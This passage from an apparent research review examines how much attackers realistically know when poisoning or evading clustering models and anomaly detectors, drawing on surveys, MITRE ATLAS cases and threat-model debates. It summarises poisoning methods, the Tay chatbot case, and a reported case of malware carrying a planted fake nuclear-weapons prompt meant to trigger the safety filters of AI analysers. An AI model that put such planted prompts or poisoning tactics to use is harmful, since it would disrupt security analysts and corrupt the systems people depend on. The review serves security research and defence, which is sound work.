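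It is also unclear whether a fixed number of examples would be enough for image encoders. Saha and colleagues tried the same trigger and target class, a breed of dog, on data sets of two sizes. When the trigger was added to test images from other classes, the classifier trained on ImageNet-100, with 650 poisoned images, assigned 9% of them to the attacker's class. On the full ImageNet, with ten times as much data and twice as many poisoned images, it assigned only 2%. Part of the difference comes from the larger number of classes, since many of the images with the trigger were classified as other breeds of dog.

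## When could a real attacker know the data or the labels?

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what the attackers knew. A real attacker can know more or less depending on where the data come from, whether correct labels exist, and which items are the attacker's own.

### Who knows the correct labels?

Suppose a supermarket groups its customers by what they buy, to find out what kinds of customer it has. There is no correct grouping, so no attacker can know it. The supermarket may later name one cluster "bargain hunters" and send its members coupons. A shopper who wants the coupons would benefit from knowing what those members buy, but this is information about the system's output, not a ground-truth label.

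Research benchmarks are different because the labels exist and anyone can download them. STL-10 comes with the correct class for 13,000 of its images, which researchers hide only from the clustering model. An attacker could have all of these labels, but nobody has much reason to attack STL-10. It stands in for an operator's own photos, and assuming that an attacker has the labels for those is generous.

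Assuming that an attacker who has the data also knows the labels is more generous when the items are hard to label. Anyone who has the photos can see which ones show dogs. At two seconds per photo, labelling 13,000 of them would take about seven hours. For pictures of everyday objects, then, the data are harder to get than the labels. For electron microscope images of cells, an attacker might have all the data and still be unable to label them.

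People who write malware may know more than the defender, because they know which family their program belongs to, while the security firm that receives the file has to work this out. Assuming that the attacker has no labels therefore understates what they know, but assuming that they have every label overstates it, since other people wrote the other files.

| Setting | Who knows the correct labels? | "The attacker knows all the labels" | "The attacker knows the labels of their own items" |
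|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring types of customer | Nobody, because there are none | Impossible | Impossible |
| Research benchmark | Anyone who downloads it | True of the benchmark, generous for the private data it stands in for | Realistic |
| Malware collection | Each author, for their own files | Generous | Realistic |

Attackers often need to know only the labels of their own items. A malware author who wants to hide a file needs to know only about that file and one member of a harmless-looking cluster. Even in the attack on Malheur, which aimed to disrupt the whole clustering, knowing the family of every sample added little.

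### Exact records and similar ones

An attacker who "knows the data" may have the exact records that the system uses, or may only be able to collect similar ones. The second is much easier:

| Data | Can an outsider get the exact records? | Can an outsider collect similar ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| Images or text from the web | Mostly, if the operator publishes a list of sources | Yes |
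| Files sent to a honeypot | Only the files they sent | Yes, by running a honeypot or using public malware feeds |
| Private photo album | Only the photos they took or shared | Sometimes, if the same people appear in public photos |
| A company's network logs | Only the traffic they sent or can observe | Partly, from another organisation's traffic |

Similar records can be enough if the attack has some room for error. In the earlier bridging example, the clusters were at 0, 1, 2 and 6, 7, 8, and an added item merged them if it landed between 3 and 5. Suppose the attacker has only a sample from a similar source, at 0.3, 1.4, 5.8 and 7.1. The middle of the gap in that sample is 3.6, so an item placed there would merge the real clusters too. With more features, there are more directions in which an estimate based on similar records can be wrong.

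The two kinds of knowledge can also have more similar effects than one might expect. Chen and colleagues' surrogate traffic shared few domain names with the target's, but the attack on Pleiades needed convincing decoys rather than matching names.

Private records sometimes leak. *ATLAS* (2020), a database of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, describes an exercise in which a test team entered a network with a valid account, found a model and its training data, and copied both. Another entry reports that researchers at the security firm Trend Micro found over 8,000 private stores of software packages exposed to the internet. The stores contained more than 1,000 AI models, and about 70% of the stores allowed outsiders to change their contents.

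An attacker with a stolen password may therefore have nearly perfect knowledge. But someone with that much access to a company's network can often do harm in more direct ways than changing its clusters.

### What companies let outsiders reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could reach. They recruited the unpaid participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities between April and July 2023. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and participants with several projects answered for one. About half of the participants had models in use.

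The next table shows the shares of participants who said that outsiders could or could not access each part of their system. The rows don't add up to 100%, since some participants skipped questions.

| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model weights | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
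| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Only 1.8% of participants, or about five people, gave outsiders access to all four. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave no access. White-box evasion, which needs the weights and the ability to submit inputs, was possible against 4.1% of the systems. Evasion that doesn't need the weights was possible against 34.6%.

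Grosse and colleagues compared their participants' answers with surveys of the research literature and concluded that research often assumes too powerful an attacker, although every kind of attack they considered was possible against some of the participants' systems. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 had the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three had the attacker alter more. Participants, however, tended to take either a large part of their training data from public sources or none of it, and fewer than 11% of them took between 10% and 30%.

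Many published attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but most survey participants who allowed queries set a limit below 100 or no limit. Only about 17% of participants let outsiders send more than 100,000. The generator that Chhabra and colleagues trained against deep clustering models processed at least 550,000 images per model. If an attacker had to send all of those as queries, at least 64% of the systems in the survey would not allow the attack. Another 19% of participants did not say how many queries they allowed.

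Attackers may know more than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, 42% of participants whose training data was closed to outsiders said that at least 1% of it came from public sources. An attacker might have seen that public part, or be able to change it at the source, as in the web-scale poisoning described earlier. Second, 48.1% of all participants started from someone else's model and trained it further. An attacker may be able to download the original model, though Pulfer and colleagues' attack on the public DINOv2 encoder mostly failed once they had retrained the whole network.

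The survey covers AI systems of all kinds, so the percentages may differ for unsupervised ones. It also treats training data and labels as one item. A respondent who said outsiders could not access the training data might work on a system with no labels, or on one whose users know the labels of everything they upload.

Grosse and colleagues list several other limits. Most participants worked in Europe or North America, and all answered in English. They reported only the forms of access they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. The study also describes practice at only one point in 2023. The paper gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and this sample was not random.

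### Intrusion detectors

Company logs deserve a closer look because anomaly detectors learn from them. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered an attacker who already controls at least one computer inside a company's network and wants to stay undetected. They judged how plausible it is for this attacker to have each kind of knowledge or access:

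| What the attacker might have | How plausible is it? |
|---|---|
| Some of the features | Realistic, because most detectors measure similar things, such as how long a connection lasts |
| All the features | Difficult |
| The detector's answers | Usually few and uncertain, unless the attacker can buy the same product |
| The training data | Unrealistic without breaking into a well-protected server, or into the vendor's network if the detector is a commercial product |
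| The trained model | Unlikely for the same reasons |
| The ability to change features directly | Very unlikely, because the attacker would have to control the part of the detector that computes them |

A detector's answers are hard for an intruder to get because its alerts go to the security staff. If the detector automatically blocks suspicious traffic, the intruder can learn something by checking which of their messages arrive. But every test creates more unusual traffic, which may reveal the intruder.

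A commercial product removes this obstacle, because the attacker can buy a copy and test it privately. Researchers did something similar with Kaspersky's antivirus software in an exercise that MITRE records. Without the company's data or labels, they collected harmless and malicious files, scanned them with the product, and used the scan results as labels to train a surrogate model. Most of the files they then altered to fool the surrogate also evaded Kaspersky's detector.

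Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attack most realistic if the attacker alters real traffic, knows some of the features, and has no access to the training data, the model or its outputs. Their review of the literature up to March 2021 lists 39 attack scenarios, and only one fits this description. In 18 of the 39, the attacker fully knows the trained model. The attack that fits lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%, so an attacker with little knowledge can still evade detection much more often.

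They are more sceptical about poisoning than the evidence on anomaly detectors warrants. They argue that an intruder can't poison a regularly retrained detector without reading its training data, because the intruder can't be sure that the detector will learn from the traffic they add. But an attacker can succeed without being sure, as the one who watched a single link on the Abilene network did. The argument is stronger for supervised detectors, where staff choose and label the training traffic. If a detector is designed to learn from everything on the network, an attacker can add to its training data by sending traffic.

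### A private training set with public sources

Malware detection is an intermediate case between public and closed data. A security firm can keep its training set private, but to keep up with new malware it has to collect files from sources that outsiders can also see and add to. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates an attack on such a firm. The target is a supervised detector, but a firm that clusters malware would collect its files in much the same way.

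The attacker in this study can't see the private training set or the firm's model. The attacker instead trains a surrogate on public data, using features the researchers assume are similar to the firm's. The surrogate catches 77% of malware, compared with 95% for the real detector.

The attacker then takes working malware and adds material from harmless programs, without changing what the malware does. They add either whole sections of a program or imports, which are entries in the list of outside functions that a program uses. The altered files enter the firm's feed, and the firm retrains its detector on them:

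| Added to each file | Malware that newly fooled the surrogate | Malware the firm catches after retraining | False alarms after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 imports | 2.9% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| 2 sections | 39.0% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 50.8% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The smallest change did the most damage but was the worst at fooling the surrogate, so an attacker who could only test on the surrogate would probably have chosen a larger one.

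The fall in the detection rate from 94.7% to 86.0% also overstates the harm. False alarms fell too, and the detector still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. The main change was a rise in its alarm threshold from 0.60 to 0.79, so the firm could probably recover most of the lost detections by lowering it.

The attack also depended on the firm mislabelling the poisoned files as harmless, as it did in the tests shown in the table. When the researchers gave the files their correct labels, the detector's performance remained stable. The damage came from the firm not knowing the correct labels, which the attacker knew all along. A clustering system has no labelling step, so an altered file can influence the clusters as soon as it enters the collection.

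As a defence, Dolejš and colleagues trained three more detectors, based on a file's bytes, its text and libraries, and its structure. The firm adds a file to its training set only if all three agree on it. This filter stopped 95.6% of the files with eight imports and eight sections, but it also rejected 15.5% of legitimate files. Those were the most heavily altered files, which did little damage, and the 95.6% figure does not cover the files with two imports. The researchers did find that the structural detector can easily detect added imports.

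The study is preliminary. It used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, while a real attacker could keep sending files for months.

### Documented attacks

Public records contain few real attacks on training data, and even fewer that resemble attacks on clustering or anomaly detection. MITRE's database classifies cases as either incidents, which are real attacks, or exercises by researchers. Of the 25 cases numbered 15 to 39 in the July 2026 version, 18 are exercises. The other seven are incidents, including stolen passwords and a man who wore wigs to fool an identity check, but none involved poisoned training data.

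Summaries of the database can give a different impression from its entries. Trend Micro calls the case of the exposed software stores a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE lists it as an exercise by the firm's own researchers.

The closest documented case to an attack on malware clustering involved VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to check. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone used a code-rewriting program to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. Some of the variants no longer ran but were still classified as the same family. The person responsible needed the original file and a free tool, and nothing suggests that they knew what else was in the antivirus firms' collections.

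Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, is a clearer case of deliberate poisoning. Users coordinated to send it racist and offensive messages, partly with a "repeat after me" command, until it produced similar messages unprompted. They knew that Tay would learn from what they wrote, and they could see its replies, but they didn't need the rest of its training data.

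Real attackers who try to evade AI systems also seem to manage with little knowledge. In 2022, researchers at the security firm Norton looked through a commercial detector's records and found phishing pages with altered brand logos. The alterations fooled the part of the detector that compares logos, but other parts still caught the pages. The attackers apparently made the changes by hand and only had to guess that a detector would look at logos.

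A more recent attack targeted language models. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that hackers put a fake request about nuclear weapons into a malicious script to trigger the safety filters of any AI system that analysed the file. This required knowing that analysts use such systems and that the systems refuse certain requests, both of which are public knowledge.

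It is hard to say how common poisoning is. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, found no figure for its frequency in the surveys and analyst reports it checked. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of harm from AI systems, contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports of security incidents with newly collected ones and had only 32 in total.

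One explanation is that such attacks really are rare. The survey of practitioners found that few companies give outsiders the access that the published attacks need. Attackers also often have easier options. In a talk on recent malicious attacks, Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, included attacks on the computers that run AI systems rather than on the models.

Many attacks may also go unnoticed. An operator without labels can't measure a fall in accuracy, and clusters change whenever new data arrive, even without an attack. A malware author who hides one file in a harmless cluster barely changes the rest of the clustering. Practitioners in the survey rated how likely they would be to notice an attack, but their answers were too evenly spread around the middle of the scale to be useful.

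Even when a company notices an attack, outsiders may learn little about it. The collection of 32 incidents was hard to analyse because published reports usually leave out important facts about the company and its system, often the ones that would show what the attacker knew.

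## Is it sound to assume the best-informed attacker?

The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that researchers often assume attackers know more than real ones are likely to. The assumption can still be sound, because a designer may want a defence to withstand attackers who know more than today's do. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the 19th century, and researchers who test machine learning models often follow them.

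### The enemy knows the system

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can change it whenever they like. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same idea in his 1949 mathematical theory of ciphers. He assumed that the enemy knows the system and how likely each key is, but not which key the users picked. Shannon considered this assumption pessimistic but realistic in the long run, since enemies eventually find out how a system works.

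Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, and to design an attack against that particular defence. Running an existing attack with its usual settings isn't enough, because its designers tuned it on other defences.

The two-cluster model from the FGSM example shows why. Its score is 4x₁ − 6x₂, and FGSM moved the item at (0.5, 0.2) from cluster A to cluster B. Suppose a defender rounds the probability of A to 0 or 1 before the model returns it. A tiny change to the item no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the item where it is. The model looks robust, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can use the gradient of the unrounded probability to move the item to (0.4, 0.3), which is in B as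 before.

Many published defences failed in a similar way. They weren't secret, but they looked strong only because they were tested with attacks that ignored how they worked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 defences that later studies showed to be weaker than reported. One of those studies, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), recommends testing every new defence with an adaptive attack, built after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

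Adaptive attacks then became standard, but assuming a knowledgeable attacker helps only if the researcher uses that knowledge well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

The test of RUC fell short of this advice, which was almost two years old by then. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone and recommend attacks that differ from each other, whereas Park and colleagues used FGSM and BIM, which is FGSM applied in several steps. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't get stronger, but Park and colleagues give results for five steps only.

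### Are labels the system, the key or the answer?

Ground-truth labels aren't part of an unsupervised system, because the system never uses them. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives no direct reason to assume that the attacker has them.

A defence shouldn't depend on keeping the labels secret, as it might with a key, even if few attackers have them. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Labels meet neither condition. If the labels of 13,000 photos leak, the operator can't issue new ones, because the photos still show the same things. An accurate clustering also reveals most of the labels. SPICE's clusters match the labels of 94% of the images in STL-10, so someone who sees the clusters and looks at a few photos from each can recover nearly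 all the labels.

The labels are most like the answer, which in cryptography would be the secret message. The comparison is imperfect because an enemy who has the message doesn't need to break the cipher, but an attacker who has the labels still has to find a way to move items between clusters.

The data set is more like part of the system than like a key, at least in classical clustering, where the data determine the clusters. It also makes a poor key, since a company can't replace its customers' photos after a leak.

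Fresh randomness is a better key than a fixed random number. CFC, the defence that makes fair clustering harder to manipulate, combines clusterings of many random subsets of the data. The operator can draw new subsets each time, so an attacker can know the method without knowing which items each subset will contain. If the operator instead added the same random number to every output, an attacker with a copy of the model could find that number by subtraction. If the copy returns 0.70 and the real service returns 0.83 for the same input, the secret number is 0.13.

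### Extra knowledge can't hurt a perfect attacker

There is also a mathematical reason to assume a well-informed attacker. As before, g(A′; θ) is the damage that the manipulated items A′ do to a system with description θ, and μ gives the probability of each θ. An attacker who doesn't know θ has to pick one A′ that does well on average. Call the best such choice A\*. An attacker who knows θ can pick a different A′ for each θ. If E is the average over μ, then:

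> max g(A′; θ) ≥ g(A\*; θ) for every θ
>
> E[max g(A′; θ)] ≥ E[g(A\*; θ)] = max E[g(A′; θ)]

Each maximum is over all the A′ the attacker can produce. The first line is true because the informed attacker could always pick A\* too. Averaging both sides gives the second line, with the informed attacker's expected damage on the left and the uninformed attacker's on the right.

To apply this to labels, we can include them in θ. Suppose a model with two clusters has 90% of its items right, and an attacker who wants to cause errors can move an item to the other cluster or leave it alone:

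| Attacker's choice | Item was right (90%) | Item was wrong (10%) | Average errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move it | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Move it only if it was right | +1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The last choice requires the label, so knowing the label lets the attacker cause 0.1 more errors per item. If the model got only 60% of items right, moving every item would add 0.2 errors per item and moving only the correct ones would add 0.6, so the label would let the attacker cause 0.4 more.

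An attacker who only wants to change the clusters would move the item whatever its label, so knowing the label would not help them.

The proof assumes that the operator acts the same way whatever the attacker knows. But an operator who discovers that the data have leaked may change the system, which could leave the attacker worse off than if they had never obtained the data.

### A well-informed attack can still be weak

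The inequality compares the best possible attacks, but researchers can test only the attacks they build. In the example with 90% accuracy, suppose the attacker with labels uses a crude method that moves 30% of the items it targets, while the attacker without labels uses one that moves 95%. The attacker with labels adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 errors per item, and the attacker without them adds 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A researcher who tested only the better-informed attacker would greatly underestimate the danger.

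Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. Some papers, for example, reported that their defence did better against white-box attacks than black-box ones. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so such a result means that the researchers didn't find the best attack. In a similar result for vector databases, the attacker with public questions often beat the one with all the stored embeddings.

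Researchers can avoid this by letting the informed attacker also use every method available to the less informed ones, and keeping whichever works best on each item. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends combining attacks in this way. Suppose a model is right about ten images, one attack fools it on images 1 to 5, and another on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone cuts accuracy to 50%, but the model is right under both attacks only on images 9 and 10, so the combined accuracy is 20%. With this method, adding another attack can never make the defence look better.

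### Testing a defence and showing a danger

How much knowledge to assume depends on what the researcher wants to show:

| | Attacker knows a lot | Attacker knows little |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails | Good evidence that the defence works, if the attack was strong | Weak evidence, since a better-informed attacker might succeed |
| The attack succeeds | The defence has a flaw, which real attackers may be unable to exploit | Good evidence of danger |

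Researchers should test a defence against a well-informed attacker, and attack as hard as possible, before claiming that it works. They should assume only what real attackers have when they claim that deployed systems are in danger.

Park and colleagues claimed that RUC makes clustering models more robust. Because this is a claim about a defence, it was appropriate to give the attacker the model's weights, and it would have been appropriate to give them the true labels too. The test was weak because the attacks were weak. Chhabra and colleagues object that the test assumed an attacker with the data set and the labels, but that assumption should normally make a test harder to pass. Their objection would be stronger if the labels had weakened the attack, as labels did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments with FGSM.

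Their complaint that RUC had no threat model is more serious. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false. If a paper claims that a model resists changes with a total length of up to 1.5, an attack that makes larger changes doesn't refute the claim. Park and colleagues stated no such limit, so it is hard to say whether Chhabra and colleagues refuted their claim or tested something outside it.

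Chhabra and colleagues made both kinds of claim. They concluded that RUC is not robust, and this conclusion is stronger because their attack used no labels, since an attacker with labels could do the same. They also concluded from their test of Face++ that their attack threatens commercial services. That conclusion holds only if the attacker is realistic, but theirs had advantages that a stranger adding photos to someone else's album would lack.

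### The cost of defending against unlikely attackers

Gilmer and colleagues have a different objection to the usual threat model, in which the attacker starts with a random image and may change it only slightly. Well over 50 papers on defences use this model. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind.

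The standard attacker thus often knows more than a real one but can do less. The inequality doesn't cover this difference, because it compares attackers who have the same options and differ only in their knowledge. For example, a clustering model that resists tiny changes by a fully informed attacker may still fail when someone who knows nothing about it crops a photo.

Carlini and colleagues reply that a test with small changes is still useful. It is precise enough for researchers to compare defences, and a model that fails it will almost certainly fail more realistic tests too, though passing it doesn't prove that a system is safe.

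Defences can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, as adversarial training did by about 10 percentage points in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's experiments. Suppose a defence has the same effect but raises accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 40%. If all errors are equally harmful, it reduces total harm only when attackers alter more than about one image in five. If an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as one on an unaltered image, one in 400 is enough. Whether the defence is worth using therefore depends on how common and how harmful attacks are, which a test against a worst-case attacker can't measure.

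Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers hold defences to a much higher standard than attacks. A new defence has to withstand an attacker with unlimited access to the model, while few reviewers ask how an attacker would get that access. They give the example of a published attack on an anomaly detector that looks for suspicious requests for patient records. A hospital employee wants to read a particular patient's record and makes other requests to cover it up. The attacker has white-box access to the detector and knows either all or part of the hospital's log of requests:

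| What the attacker knows | Target request escapes detection | Covering requests escape detection |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 77% | 100% |
| Part of the log | 70% | 25% |

Knowing only part of the data barely affected the main request, but it made the cover-up much more likely to raise alarms. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even the partly informed attacker needed to know about 24,700 requests from a single week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week, assuming one request per patient. That assumption is probably too low, but the gap is very large. An accomplice in the IT department could supply the rest of the log, but might be able to bypass the detector anyway.

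*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that real intruders can't get the gradients of a network intrusion detector, so defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this criticism. The researchers, who came from universities and companies, searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of an attack that used gradients. They also examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages they examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks that are decades old.

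A model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries. The detector delays its response and combines the results of several layers, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught them.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend judging attacks by all the resources they require, including people's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that appeared at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

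They also found that researchers use the same words for different amounts of knowledge. One paper they quote uses "white-box" for an attacker who has the training data, and another uses it for an attacker who doesn't. A reader who sees only that a defence passed a white-box test can't tell whether the attacker had the training data.

It is difficult to prove that real attackers don't use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit this at the end of their presentation of the paper, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". An investigator who finds an altered file may be unable to tell how the attacker chose the changes.

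Attackers may not need gradients to find a weakness that a researcher found with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. This takes more attempts than using gradients to calculate which changes look promising, and the attacker still needs some way to check the results.

Attackers can also gain more access over time. A company may publish a previously private model, an employee may leak the data, or an outsider may train a surrogate model on the system's outputs. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may then fail without warning.

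Testing the worst case can also reveal rare faults, which matters even if nobody attacks the system. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while someone who deliberately searches for failures might find it.

The two groups disagree most directly about weaker defences. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since these are the most common. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Both can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of knowledge. Anyone can read a paper that describes a defence, so it is risky to assume that attackers won't, but a company's private data are much harder to get. A defence that works only against outsiders without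 the data can be worth having if its designers state this limit and test the defence against outsiders who know how it works.

### The debate since 2025

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is getting worse as research moves from image classifiers to large language models (LLMs). After a decade of work, even small changes to images remain a largely unsolved problem. Research on language models often lets the attacker enter any text, and sometimes retrain the model. It is also harder to tell whether an attack succeeded, because harmful answers have no equivalent of the label that shows when an image classifier is wrong.

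Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge the answers. This can favour a defence that filters answers much as the judge does, since both will tend to miss the same harmful ones. Clustering has a similar problem. A researcher without ground-truth labels has to choose another measure of damage, and a defence may do well on that measure without protecting what the operator cares about.

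Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying attacks: to find weaknesses in real systems and to understand machine learning better. They want researchers to state in each paper which aim they are pursuing. For real systems, a demonstration can be valuable even if the problem is loosely defined, as long as the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with precise rules. They are also wary of companies' hidden layers of defence, which protect users but prevent outsiders from testing the models thoroughly.

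Researchers still often assume that the attacker knows all the data. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) study the poisoning of models that predict a number, such as the time until a machine needs repair. They criticise earlier work for unrealistic threat models, but they also assume what they describe as a worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data, the features and the model. Because this is supervised learning, the training data include the correct answers. The attacker doesn't know which defence the victim uses.

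That is the reverse of Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker has the private data but not the design of the defence. It suits the paper's claim about its attack better than the claim about its defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show that their attack gets past several existing defences, which is more convincing because they didn't adapt it to any of them. They also propose a defence, BayesClean, which rejects training items according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. An attacker who doesn't know about BayesClean is a weak test of it, because one who did could try to choose poisoned items that it would accept.
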